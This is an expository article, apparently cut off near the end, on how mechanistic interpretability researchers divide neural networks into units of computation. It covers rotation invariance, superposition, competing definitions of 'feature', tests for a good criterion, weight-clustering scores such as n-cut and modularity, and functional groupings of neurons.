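# Criteria for individuating units of computation inside neural networks

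## What does it mean to say that a network contains distinct units?

Neural networks are computer programs that learn from data how to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, but afterwards nobody can explain how the program works the way a programmer can explain code written by hand. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to supply such explanations by describing networks in terms of parts, which they call modules, features, circuits or mechanisms. To use any of these terms, they need a rule for where one part ends and the next begins, and they have several, which often divide the same network differently. A unit, in the most general sense, is whatever counts as one distinct part of the network's computation under a given rule.

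### What a network is made of

A layer is a step that turns one list of numbers into another. Each number in the new list comes from one neuron, which multiplies each incoming number by a separate weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. One common function, the ReLU, keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero. A neuron's output on a given input is its activation. A layer of a thousand neurons has a vector of a thousand activations, which one can picture as a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Training changes the weights, which stay fixed afterward, while the activations change with every input.

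The language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are transformers, which have a little more structure than the networks just described. For each token (a word or piece of a word), the model keeps a running vector called the residual stream. Attention heads bring in information from other positions in the text. MLP blocks, which are small networks of the kind just described, transform the vector at a single position. Both heads and blocks add their results to the stream instead of overwriting it. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the input token's vector and everything the heads and blocks have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

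*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) rejects the named parts of a network's architecture, such as neurons, attention heads and layers, as its units of computation. Neurons and attention heads each respond to several unrelated things. Some representations seem to spread over several layers, yet experiments that edit individual layers suggest that a whole layer is too coarse a unit. Training determines which of the operations the architecture makes available end up working together.

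Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares understanding a neural network to reverse engineering a compiled program. An engineer has to find out which memory cells together hold one variable before the instructions that act on them make sense. A network's activations have to be divided into variables in the same way, and its weights are no easier to divide. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) starts from the observation that a network's parameters form a single vector with no obvious decomposition into parts.

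### One function, two sets of parts

A small example shows how the problem arises. Suppose a layer has two coordinates, which hold the brightness *a* and the width *b* of an object in a picture, so its activation is (*a*, *b*). The next layer computes 2*a* + *b*, with weights 2 and 1. For an object with *a* = 3 and *b* = 1, the result is 7.

If we rotate the coordinate system by 45 degrees, the activation becomes ((*a* + *b*)/√2, (*b* − *a*)/√2), which is about (2.83, −1.41) for the same object. Rotating the next layer's weights in the same way changes them from (2, 1) to (3/√2, −1/√2). The two products are now 6 and 1, and their sum is still 7. The two networks' sums match for all values of *a* and *b*, so no experiment on inputs and outputs can distinguish them. But someone who inspects the networks coordinate by coordinate will find a brightness unit and a width unit in the first, and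 units for the sum and difference of brightness and width in the second.

For an activation *h*, the next weights *W* and a rotation *Q*, the product (*hQ*)(*Q*ᵀ*W*) equals *hW*, because *Q* and its transpose *Q*ᵀ cancel. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that rotating every matrix whose output goes into a transformer's residual stream, and counter-rotating every matrix that takes its input from there, leaves the transformer's output unchanged. This works when the normalisation between blocks is RMSNorm, which only divides a vector by its length, because rotation doesn't change length. Networks with the more elaborate LayerNorm must be converted first. Ashkboos and colleagues used this result to shrink models by rotating them so that the directions with the least variation lined up with coordinates, then deleting those coordinates. They removed up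 to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and kept 99% of its performance on the tasks they tested.

Han (2026), in *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes*, measured how badly a comparison of coordinates can mislead by rotating the 896-dimensional activations at layer 12 of a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The summed squared difference between the original and rotated activations rose to about 700,000, although a matching change to the later weights would leave the model's function unchanged. Two measures that depend only on how the activations for different inputs lie relative to one another stayed at zero.

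The example rules out the coordinates of the residual stream as units, because they are arbitrary, but it doesn't rule out directions. The direction along which brightness varies exists in both networks and rotates with the space. To find it, a researcher needs evidence other than the axes. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) mentions the standard trick for word vectors, subtracting the vector for "woman" from the vector for "man" and taking the result as a gender direction.

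The freedom to rotate also stops at a nonlinearity. A pair of ReLUs turns (3, −1) into (3, 0), but rotating the vector 45 degrees clockwise, applying the ReLUs, and rotating back gives (1, 1). The computation inside an MLP block therefore singles out the neurons' axes, which Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. Even the residual stream is less uniform than the theorem would allow. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes how training leaves certain axes with statistics unlike the rest. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) relays the explanation that Adam, a widely used training algorithm, makes updates that depend on the choice of axes.

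### Why neurons lost their place

Some neurons in a privileged basis are good candidates for units. In the image classifier InceptionV1, researchers found neurons that respond to curves and little else. Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in large language models seem to rarely match one clean property of the input.

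Their explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network represents. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent each feature with its own nearly perpendicular direction. This causes some interference between features, but it does little harm as long as few features are present at once.

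Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features occurred often, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, it kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it kept all five as the corners of a pentagon, so neither dimension stood for a single feature.

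It is uncertain how far this carries over to large models. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large models as a hypothesis, and they cite a result by Lecomte and colleagues that polysemantic neurons can arise even when a network has enough neurons for all its features. Superposition is therefore one explanation of the polysemanticity that researchers observe, but the case against the neuron as the default unit depends only on neurons being polysemantic, whatever the cause.

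### The proposed replacements

Researchers have tried six main kinds of criterion in its place.

- Clusters of weights: neurons form a graph with the weights as links, and a module is a group with strong links inside it and weak links to the outside.
- Groups with a shared function: a module is a set of neurons that serve the same task, whatever their wiring looks like.
- Sparse dictionary features: a sparse autoencoder, a second and smaller network, learns to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large dictionary, and each vector is a candidate unit.
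- Circuits: the unit is a part of the network's computational graph that carries out a given task.
- Causal variables: researchers begin with an algorithm that the network might be running and look for the part that holds each quantity in it.
- Parameter components: a method splits the weights into vectors that add up to the original, chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them.

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, complain that studies of mechanisms often leave their basic causal units undefined. They also point out that neurons, heads and layers can be listed directly from the network, while finding a direction that lies between the axes of activation space takes an extra tool, such as a trained classifier or an autoencoder. The units found this way may depend partly on the tool's settings.

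### What counts as a feature

The most common word for a unit, "feature", has no agreed meaning. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, including arbitrary mixtures. Olah objects that a detector for cars seems importantly different from a detector for "car and cat". The second admits only properties that people can understand, which would exclude a chemical regularity that a protein-folding program had learned but chemists didn't know about. The third, which they had in mind while writing, defines a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they concede that this is slightly circular.

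Later work has added more definitions of "feature". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, list four uses of the word: a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in an autoencoder's dictionary and a node in a circuit. They then adopt another, any subspace of a representation, and use experiments to determine whether a given subspace is meaningful. The survey *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines features as directions that correspond to interpretable concepts. Barez and colleagues require a geometric structure whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) uses the word for a unit in the autoencoder's own layer.

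These differences determine what an experiment can show. If a feature is an entry in the dictionary, an autoencoder finds features in any network by definition. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, each entry is a guess that can turn out to be wrong. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, trace part of the confusion to philosophers' distinction between the vehicle of a representation (the neuron or direction inside the network) and its content (the curve or the Golden Gate Bridge that it stands for). Sharkey and colleagues note that many researchers now call a dictionary entry a "latent". This is useful because it reserves "feature" for a property of the input that the network represents, usually by a direction, and leaves open whether a particular latent matches one.

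### Six tests for a criterion

How a network is divided into units has practical consequences. Sharkey and colleagues list among the field's goals monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous cognition, editing their mechanisms and predicting how they will act in new situations. All of these depend on identifying the right units. Suppose that a developer wants to remove a model's ability to write malware and deletes the unit that seems responsible. The model will get worse at ordinary programming if the unit also served that purpose, and it will still be able to write malware if another part can do the same job. A monitor attached to one direction can likewise miss what the model represents elsewhere. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusing requests may not be the only place where the model represents refusal. Testing from outside cannot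 rule out these failures, since it can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent.

A criterion that is to carry this weight should pass six tests.

1. Networks that compute the same function in the same way get the same units; otherwise the units partly describe the coordinates. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose representing networks in a form that certain function-preserving changes to the weights leave alone. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) turns the idea into an experiment: rotate the hidden coordinates, hold the output fixed, and any change in a measurement must come from the coordinates. The words "in the same way" are needed. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) describes an older axiom, implementation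 invariance, which demands the same explanation for any two networks that agree on every input. For units that is too strong, because two programs can sort a list by different steps.

2. The answer is unique, apart from differences like rotation that do not affect the computation. If several incompatible answers pass, passing is poor evidence for any of them. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) enumerated the candidate explanations of small networks and found multiple circuits that reproduced the behaviour with zero error.

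3. The units are stable across random seeds and reasonable settings, since a unit that disappears on a second run may belong to the run. The seed can be that of the method or that of the network's own training. Comparisons between separately trained networks need an alignment step first if *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) is right in its hypothesis that such networks differ by a rotation of the residual stream.

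4. The result beats a control comparison, the same measurement on a shuffled, random or untrained counterpart, because a method may return tidy structure where there is none to find. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that automatic scores for how well a latent can be explained may come out high even on random structure.

5. Interventions bear the units out: a part that is supposed to do something should make a difference when someone changes it. Mueller and colleagues measure the difference as an indirect effect, the value of some output score when the unit takes its natural value minus the score when the experimenter sets it to another. Barez and colleagues want to know whether the unit is necessary for the behaviour, sufficient for it and specific to it. The choice of replacement value can change the verdict. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), setting neurons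 to zero and resampling their values gave completely opposed results for the same neurons.

6. The study states its grain, meaning how fine the units are, and justifies it. One can nearly always split a unit further or merge it with a neighbour, so two studies may count different numbers of units in one network without contradicting each other.

Philosophers are most likely to dispute the demand for uniqueness. Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which level is the real one, and on this view a decomposition of a network is justified by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for some purpose. They also allow models that cut across one another when the aims differ. That is a good reason not to expect one list of units for every purpose. It is a much weaker defence of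 a criterion that returns two incompatible lists for the same purpose at the same grain, because a developer deciding what to delete would still not know which list to use.

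## Do a network's weights divide into clusters, and what would that show?

One way to look for units is to examine only how a network's neurons connect, not what the network does. A group of neurons that connect mainly to one another may have its own function, and a researcher could hope to study the group in isolation. This search uses only the weights, so it doesn't depend on the choice of inputs. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) tried it in *Clusterability in Neural Networks* on image classifiers, from very small ones to some that were standard at the time.

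### Turning a network into a graph

Every neuron, input pixel and output becomes a node in a graph. A link joins two neurons in neighbouring layers, and its strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so −3 counts the same as 3. The graph does not include the nonlinearity or the biases, which are constants that neurons add to their sums. In a convolutional network, which passes small filters over an image, each node is a channel, which holds one filter's outputs at all positions. The strength of the link between two channels is the sum of the absolute weights in the slice of filter that joins them.

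A network with six nodes can illustrate the rest of the method. Inputs x1 and x2 feed ReLU neurons h1 and h2, which feed outputs y1 and y2. The weights along each track (x1 to h1 to y1, and x2 to h2 to y2) are all 1, and the only cross-connection, from x2 to h1, has a weight of 0.2. In a drawing of this network, the obvious place to cut is between the two tracks.

### Scoring a division

A neuron's degree is the total strength of its links, and a cluster's volume is the total degree of its neurons. The normalised cut, or n-cut, takes the weight that leaves each cluster, divides it by the cluster's volume, and adds up the results:

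n-cut(X₁, …, Xₖ) = Σᵢ W(Xᵢ, everything else) / vol(Xᵢ)

In the example, the first track has degrees of 1, 2.2 and 1, for a volume of 4.2. The second has degrees of 1.2, 2 and 1, also for a volume of 4.2. The weight between the tracks is 0.2, so the n-cut is 0.2/4.2 + 0.2/4.2, or about 0.095. A lower n-cut means a cleaner division. Without the division by volume, the best cut would often separate a single weakly connected neuron from the rest of the network.

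Filan and colleagues explain the n-cut in terms of probability. If you pick one of the *k* clusters at random, then pick one of the link-ends attached to it, with heavier links more likely to be picked, the chance that the link leads out of the cluster is the n-cut divided by *k*. For the two tracks, this chance is about 1 in 21.

The other common score is modularity, or Q, which Newman and Girvan devised for networks of any kind. Q is the fraction of all link weight that falls inside clusters, minus the fraction expected if the links were random but every node kept its degree. With *m* for the total link weight and *w*ᵢ for the weight inside cluster *i*, it is

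Q = Σᵢ [ *w*ᵢ/*m* − (vol(Xᵢ)/2*m*)² ]

In the example, 4 of the 4.2 units of weight, or 95%, lie inside the tracks. Two clusters of equal volume would get 50% by chance. Q is the difference, 0.45, and its maximum for two clusters is 0.5. A higher Q means a cleaner division. Both scores can also be computed from measures other than weights, and *Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) applies Q to links that measure how similarly neurons behave.

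### Finding the clusters

The number of possible divisions grows far too fast for researchers to check them all, so they use a four-step approximation called spectral clustering.

1. Write the link strengths as a matrix *A* and the degrees as a diagonal matrix *D*. Compute the normalised Laplacian, *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*).
2. Find its *k* eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns a number to every neuron, and a small eigenvalue means that strongly linked neurons get similar numbers.
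3. Use those *k* numbers as the neuron's coordinates, so that each neuron becomes a point in *k*-dimensional space.
4. Group the points with k-means, which places *k* centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves every centre to the average of its points, and repeats until nothing changes.

For the six-node network with *k* = 2, the first eigenvector gives every node the same number, so it can't distinguish them. The second, scaled so that h1 gets 1.0, gives 1.1 to x1 and y1, −0.8 to x2, −1.1 to h2 and −1.2 to y2. K-means separates the positive numbers from the negative ones and recovers the two tracks.

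The algorithm returns *k* clusters for any graph, including a random one, so a study needs a control. Filan and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of a trained network to make 50 copies (100 for the largest networks), then clustered each copy. They call a network absolutely clusterable to the extent that its n-cut is low, and relatively clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffled copies.

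### What the 2021 experiments found

Their main experiments used networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), and divided into 12 clusters. They varied two things. One was the training method: plain, with dropout (which sets random activations to zero during training), or with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (L1) or on their squares (L2). The other was pruning, a final phase of training that deletes 90% of the weights. The results for MNIST, averaged over five networks per row, were these:

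| Training | n-cut, unpruned | Shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies | n-cut, pruned | Shuffled copies | Networks below all 50 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10.02 | 10.17 | 5 of 5 | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| Dropout | 9.97 | 10.30 | 5 of 5 | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| L1 penalty | 9.06 | 6.50 | 0 of 5 | 10.06 | 2.72 | 0 of 5 |
| L2 penalty | 9.64 | 9.39 | 1 of 5 | 8.34 | 8.60 | 3 of 5 |

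Plain and dropout networks were always easier to divide into clusters than their shuffled copies. Pruning lowered the n-cut, and dropout widened the gap between a network and its copies. The L1 networks, however, were much harder to divide than their shuffled copies, probably because when most weights are close to zero, shuffling the rest leaves some small groups of neurons almost disconnected. Similarly, a few networks trained with the L2 penalty had n-cuts near zero because tiny groups of neurons had become disconnected. The researchers judged that these scores misrepresented most of the network, so they retrained the networks until such scores no longer appeared.

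The gaps are reliable but small. An n-cut of 8.35 over 12 clusters means that about 70% of the weight attached to an average cluster leads out of it, compared with about 86% in an untrained network. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the study that used four clusters, called its trained networks "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, reached the same conclusion using a different score, the share of squared weight that stays inside clusters. When they divided a classifier of small photographs (the CIFAR-10 dataset) into two clusters, the share was 0.6, compared with the 0.5 that a random division would give.

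Any structure the networks have seems to come from learning. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random noise with random labels, which the networks could not learn. After pruning, these networks had an average n-cut of 9.34, and their shuffled copies averaged 9.33. They then cut the dataset to 3,000 images so that networks could memorise it. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised it, and each was easier to divide than all of its shuffled copies.

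It is less clear what kind of learning produces this clustering. The researchers guessed that clusters form when separate parts of a network compute separate things, and tested this with "halves" datasets, in which each image contains two squeezed pictures side by side. In one version, both pictures belong to the same class, which is the label. In the other, they are unrelated, and the label is the sum of their class numbers modulo 10. The second version should favour a network that handles each half separately and then combines the results. Networks trained on it did cluster more strongly relative to their shuffled copies. For pruned MNIST networks, the average gap was 0.72, against 0.11 for the same-class version. On the clothing pictures, though, the networks trained on unrelated halves had slightly higher n-cuts in absolute terms.

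A second hypothesis, that different regions of a network specialise in different kinds of input, did worse. If it were true, a network trained on a mixture of digits and pictures of vertical lines should divide more easily than one trained on either alone, but the mixed network's n-cut fell between those of the other two.

Results for convolutional networks depended heavily on the training method. None of the small pruned networks had a lower n-cut than all of its shuffled copies. VGG, a mid-sized network trained on CIFAR-10, did in all five runs with dropout and pruning (6.34, against 7.98 for the copies), but with pruning alone its n-cut was more than twice that of its copies. Six published networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 copies.

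The ImageNet figures show why the two kinds of clusterability should be reported separately. ResNet-50 had an n-cut of 4.125, and its shuffled copies averaged 4.185 with a standard deviation of 0.001. The difference is highly significant statistically, but it is less than 2% of the n-cut. Inception-V3 had the lowest n-cut of the six networks, 2.91, but its shuffled copies scored 2.94. Its designers built it out of parallel branches, which survive shuffling, so nearly all of its clusterability was there before training.

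The results also depend on the number of clusters. For pruned networks, the results with 4, 7 or 10 clusters resembled those with 12. With 2 clusters, none of the 40 networks beat all of its shuffled copies, so whatever structure they have is not a division into two halves.

### The same function with a different cut

Multiplying a ReLU's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10. One can therefore multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10 without changing the network's function. This is a problem for any score based on raw weights, because the rescaling can change the score.

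In the six-node network, doing this to h1 changes its incoming weights from 1 and 0.2 to 10 and 2, and its outgoing weight from 1 to 0.1. The weight between the two tracks is now 2, and their volumes rise to 22.2 for the first and 6 for the second. The n-cut is 2/22.2 + 2/6, or about 0.42, more than four times its old value. Q falls from 0.45 to 0.19.

The boundary also moves. Putting x2 in the first cluster and leaving only h2 and y2 in the second now gives an n-cut of 0.37, which is better than cutting between the tracks. In spectral clustering, the second eigenvector has values of 1.0 for h1, 1.3 for x1 and y1, −1.7 for x2, −6.1 for h2 and −7.7 for y2, and k-means also groups x2 with the first track. Two networks that compute the same function by the same steps therefore get different units, so clustering on raw weights fails the first of the six tests.

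Filan and colleagues encountered this freedom when they trained networks with a penalty on poor clusterability, because training could lower the penalty by rescaling neurons without making the network any more modular. To prevent this, they rescaled every hidden neuron after each training step so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias had length √2, and adjusted the outgoing weights to compensate. In the example, this rescaling turns both versions into the same network, with an n-cut of 0.123 between the tracks.

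The remedy works for this kind of rescaling, but they used it only in the experiments with the penalty, so the scores for ordinary networks, including those in the table, come from raw weights. Comparison with shuffled copies doesn't correct for differences in scale, because the copies inherit the trained network's scales. The choice of √2 is also a convention, taken from a common way of setting initial weights. A length of 1 would give an n-cut of 0.093 for the same network. N-cuts computed at one fixed length can be compared with one another, but a single value means little. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary training to produce tenfold differences in scale between neurons, so the published comparisons may well hold after normalisation, but raw scores can't establish that.

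A more recent score avoids the problem by design. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, measures how well one component's output lines up with what another component reads from the residual stream. If the first writes through a matrix *W* and the second reads through a matrix *R*, their coupling coefficient is

C = ‖*RW*‖ / (‖*R*‖ ‖*W*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Dividing by the sizes of *R* and *W* cancels any factor of ten. A rotation of the residual stream leaves C unchanged as well. For two neurons, C is simply the cosine of the angle between the direction that one writes and the direction that the other reads, ignoring its sign. It also has an exact chance level: if one side is rotated at random in a stream of *d* dimensions, C² averages 1/*d*. The drawback is that C says nothing about a component's overall strength, so a neuron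 with almost no effect on the output can count as much as an influential one.

### Do the clusters have functions?

A clean division of the weights would be of little use if the resulting groups had no particular function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) examined whether such groups do have one, using the same kinds of network. They divided the smaller networks into 16 clusters and the ImageNet networks into 32, split each cluster by layer, and compared every resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

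They measured each group's importance and coherence. A group is important if accuracy drops when its neurons are ablated, and coherent if its neurons respond to related things. They tested coherence in several ways. In one test, they generated an image that excited the whole group as strongly as possible, reasoning that a single image can do this well only if the neurons detect similar features. In another, they checked whether ablating the group reduced accuracy much more on some classes than on others.

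Whether clustering finds groups that matter more than random ones depends on whether one looks at the best groups or the typical one. In VGG-16, an ImageNet network, the groups found from the weights of the whole network scored 1.21 for importance, where 1 means no difference from random groups. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10 they scored only 0.68, so the typical group mattered less than a random one. But more groups than expected by chance still ranked near the top of their comparison sets, so clustering had found a few very important groups among many less important ones.

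Results on coherence were also mixed. The generated images activated the VGG-16 groups slightly more than random groups (1.04), but activated the CIFAR-10 groups less than random groups (0.87). On average, in every condition tested, the damage from ablating a group varied less across classes than the damage from ablating random neurons. However, when the researchers clustered the CIFAR-10 network on the weights of the whole network, more groups than expected by chance affected some classes much more than others when ablated. Hod and colleagues conclude that the groups may carry out coherent sub-tasks, though not ones tied to a class. They got broadly similar results when they built the graph from correlations between activations instead of weights. In *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis that covers both studies, Filan (2024) concludes that clustering finds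 important and coherent groups, but that not all the groups it finds are like that. Each cluster therefore still needs to be tested before it can be treated as a unit of computation.

One could reply that these networks barely had clusters, and that groups with very weak links between them would specialise. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, tested this with a network built from two modules of 25 neurons. Each module has dense internal connections and receives its own handwritten digit. The network must recognise one of the two digits, and which one depends on whether they have the same parity. In principle the modules need to exchange only one bit. The experimenters set *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the modules that exist, which fixes Q at (1 − *p*)/[2(1 + *p*)].

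They measured specialisation in three ways: by training a separate classifier to read each digit from each module, by ablating one module at a time, and by checking how much a module's state depended on each digit. By all three measures, the modules specialised only weakly even when Q was above 0.4, out of a maximum of 0.5. Specialisation rose steeply as Q approached that maximum.

This is probably because Q measures the proportion of links that cross a boundary, and a small proportion can still carry a lot of information. A Q of 0.4 corresponds to *p* of about 1 in 9, which leaves about 70 of 625 possible connections in place. That is few compared with the connections inside a module, but more than enough to pass on which digit a module was given.

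Béna and Goodman also found that modules specialised more when the two digits were statistically independent, when neurons or cross-connections were scarce, and when each module received its own input. This is a toy system, and a large model might behave differently, but it is enough to show that separate wiring does not guarantee separate function.

The method gives a better result on transformers. Wang computed coupling coefficients for every pair of attention heads in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and sorted the heads into communities. One community contained all five of the model's induction heads, which copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. Ablating that community reduced the model's ability to copy from its context by 94.7%. The grouping is stronger evidence than the ablation, because it came from the weights alone, with no text run through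 the model, whereas removing every induction head should stop copying however the heads were found. The community also held two of the three heads that perform the last step of a different known task, picking the right name to complete a sentence, so it covers more than one function. The coefficients also show only which channels the weights make possible, and some of those channels may carry little on real text.

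### Networks trained to be modular

Filan and colleagues tried two ways to make networks cluster more strongly than they do under ordinary training. The first, a penalty on poor clusterability, lowered the n-cut of small pruned networks from 7.11 to 5.51, but test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. The second takes less compute and changes only the initial weights. They randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, weakened the initial weights between neurons with different tags, strengthened the others, and then trained as usual. The n-cut of pruned MNIST networks fell from 8.88 to 5.75 with almost no change in accuracy. Neither method worked for convolutional networks.

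Golechha and colleagues added their clusterability score to the training objective. They trained a small transformer to solve modular addition perfectly with every component completely divided into clusters. They also applied the method to image classifiers and language models, and tested whether the clusters performed separate functions by running the network with only one cluster switched on or only one switched off.

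Some clusters in the CIFAR-10 classifier had specialised, including one that was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But clusters in classifiers trained without the penalty specialised to a similar degree. In GPT-2 and Pythia, another family of language models, a single cluster usually could not make a correct prediction on its own, with or without the penalty. The penalty did make the circuits behind individual classes in the image classifier smaller and therefore easier to trace.

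Weak links between groups therefore don't produce specialisation, even when training enforces them. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, argue that modules should come from how a network uses its neurons. They divide a layer into blocks and let only the block with the largest activation pass on its output. An added term in the training objective, which doesn't use class labels, favours a clear winner for each input and equal use of the blocks across inputs. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's, and related classes, such as breeds of dog, went to the same block about three times as often as expected by chance. When they left all blocks active during training, the blocks still developed preferences for certain classes, but they came to rely on one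 another and could not work alone.

A third approach gives neurons positions in space and penalises long connections, by analogy with the resources that wiring uses in a brain. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this approach to networks trained by reinforcement learning and adds steps to extract the modules and work out what each one does.

This work shows that many tasks have modular solutions, but not that ordinary training finds them. The need for a special objective suggests that it mostly doesn't. Networks with and without the random tags reached the same accuracy but differed greatly in how well they divided, and the clusters presumably followed the tags, which were meaningless. The task therefore left the arrangement of the neurons largely undetermined. The clusters in such a network are real, and interventions may confirm them, but they exist because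 the training was designed to produce them.

### Modules that no grouping of neurons can find

Failing to find clusters is also weak evidence that a network has no modules. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) studied recurrent networks, which process inputs over time, trained on 11 tasks borrowed from psychology. In one task the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in another it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. For each pair of candidate modules, they measured whether ablating one harmed only the first task and ablating the other harmed only the second.

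In networks whose nonlinearity was tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, grouping neurons by how much each varied on each task scored 0.00, and searching for a better assignment of neurons to tasks reached only 0.08. The score rose to 0.37 when the researchers first rotated the activation space, so that each module was a set of directions instead of a set of neurons, and to 0.47 when they used a more general linear transformation. The two tasks relied on partly separate parts of the activation space, but most neurons contributed to both to a similar degree. Clustering the neurons could not have revealed this separation, regardless of the clustering score or how the weights were normalised.

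## Do trained networks contain groups of neurons with separate functions?

Researchers who use a functional criterion ignore the wiring and group neurons that have similar functions. "Similar" is hard to define. It could mean that the same inputs activate two neurons or that both neurons have the same effect on the network's output, and a pair can meet one definition but not the other.

### Responding alike and acting alike

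In *Clustering units in neural networks*, Lange, Rolnick and Kording call similarity of response "upstream" and similarity of effect "downstream", and define two measures of each. In the formulas below, *h*ᵢ is the activation of neuron *i*, and each average is over the inputs in a dataset. The bars denote absolute value, so exact opposites count as similar.

- Covariance (upstream): |average of (*h*ᵢ − mean of *h*ᵢ)(*h*ⱼ − mean of *h*ⱼ)|. This is high when the two activations rise and fall together from one input to the next.
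- Input sensitivity (upstream): |average of ∂*h*ᵢ/∂*x* · ∂*h*ⱼ/∂*x*|. This is high when the same small changes to the input *x* affect both neurons.
- Output sensitivity (downstream): |average of ∂*y*/∂*h*ᵢ · ∂*y*/∂*h*ⱼ|. This is high when small changes to the two neurons push the outputs *y* the same way.
- Loss Hessian (downstream): |average of ∂²*L*/∂*h*ᵢ∂*h*ⱼ|. This is high when the effect of one neuron on the loss *L*, the error that training reduces, depends on the value of the other.

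The two families of measures can divide the same network differently. Suppose a small network has two inputs, *a* and *b*, which are positive, independent and equally variable. Neurons h1 and h2 copy *a*, while h3 and h4 copy *b*. One output is h1 + h3 and the other is h2 − h4. Both upstream measures pair h1 with h2 and h3 with h4, and give zero for every other pair. Both downstream measures, with squared error as the loss, pair h1 with h3 and h2 with h4. Each division has a Q of 0.5, the maximum for two clusters, on its own family's measures and −0.5 on the other's. Neither division is a mistake, because you would ablate h1 and h2 to remove the network's information about *a*, but h1 and h3 to disable the first output.

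Lange, Rolnick and Kording tested whether real networks behave like this. They trained 270 small networks to classify handwritten digits, varying the dropout and weight penalties, and kept the 249 that reached 80% accuracy. In each hidden layer of 64 neurons, they looked for the division with the highest Q, using similarities in place of weights. They did this with all four measures and a rescaled version of each that stops the most variable neurons from dominating.

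The upstream measures mostly agreed with one another about which neurons belong together, and so did the downstream measures, but the two families agreed little with each other, which the researchers had not expected. Every comparison was between divisions of the same layer of the same network, so only the definition of similarity can explain the difference.

The researchers also ran the analysis on 500 untrained networks. Much of the agreement among downstream measures was also present in these networks, so this agreement is poor evidence that training had organised the neurons by their effects. The agreement among upstream measures appeared only with training.

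The researchers had predicted that dropout would lower Q by spreading each function over many neurons, but it raised Q more than either weight penalty did. The number of clusters hardly changed, and they concluded that neurons within a cluster had become near-copies of one another. A high Q can therefore reflect redundancy, which is not what most people mean by a module.

The networks are tiny, and the researchers concede that recognising digits may have no meaningful modular solution. Still, their result means that a claim about a network's modules is incomplete without specifying whether the neurons share causes or effects. In particular, finding a group of neurons that respond to medical text doesn't show that the network relies on that group to answer medical questions.

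### Measuring what modules tell each other

Another approach defines modules by how little information they exchange. CallumMcDougall (2022) proposed a way to measure this in *Selection Theorems*, a series of AI Alignment Forum posts written with Lucius Bushnaq and Avery. The team objected that Q and the n-cut describe the architecture rather than the flow of information. For example, a large weight into a neuron that never activates raises the score but carries no information.

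The standard measure of shared information is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing the value of *B* tells you about *C*:

I(*B*:*C*) = Σ P(*b*, *c*) log₂ [ P(*b*, *c*) / (P(*b*) P(*c*)) ]

A measure of the information shared by two groups of neurons can't distinguish communication between them from a common cause. Suppose a network counts the ducks in a picture with one group and the shadows with another, and neither group receives anything from the other. Ducks cast shadows, so the two counts are correlated and the groups share information.

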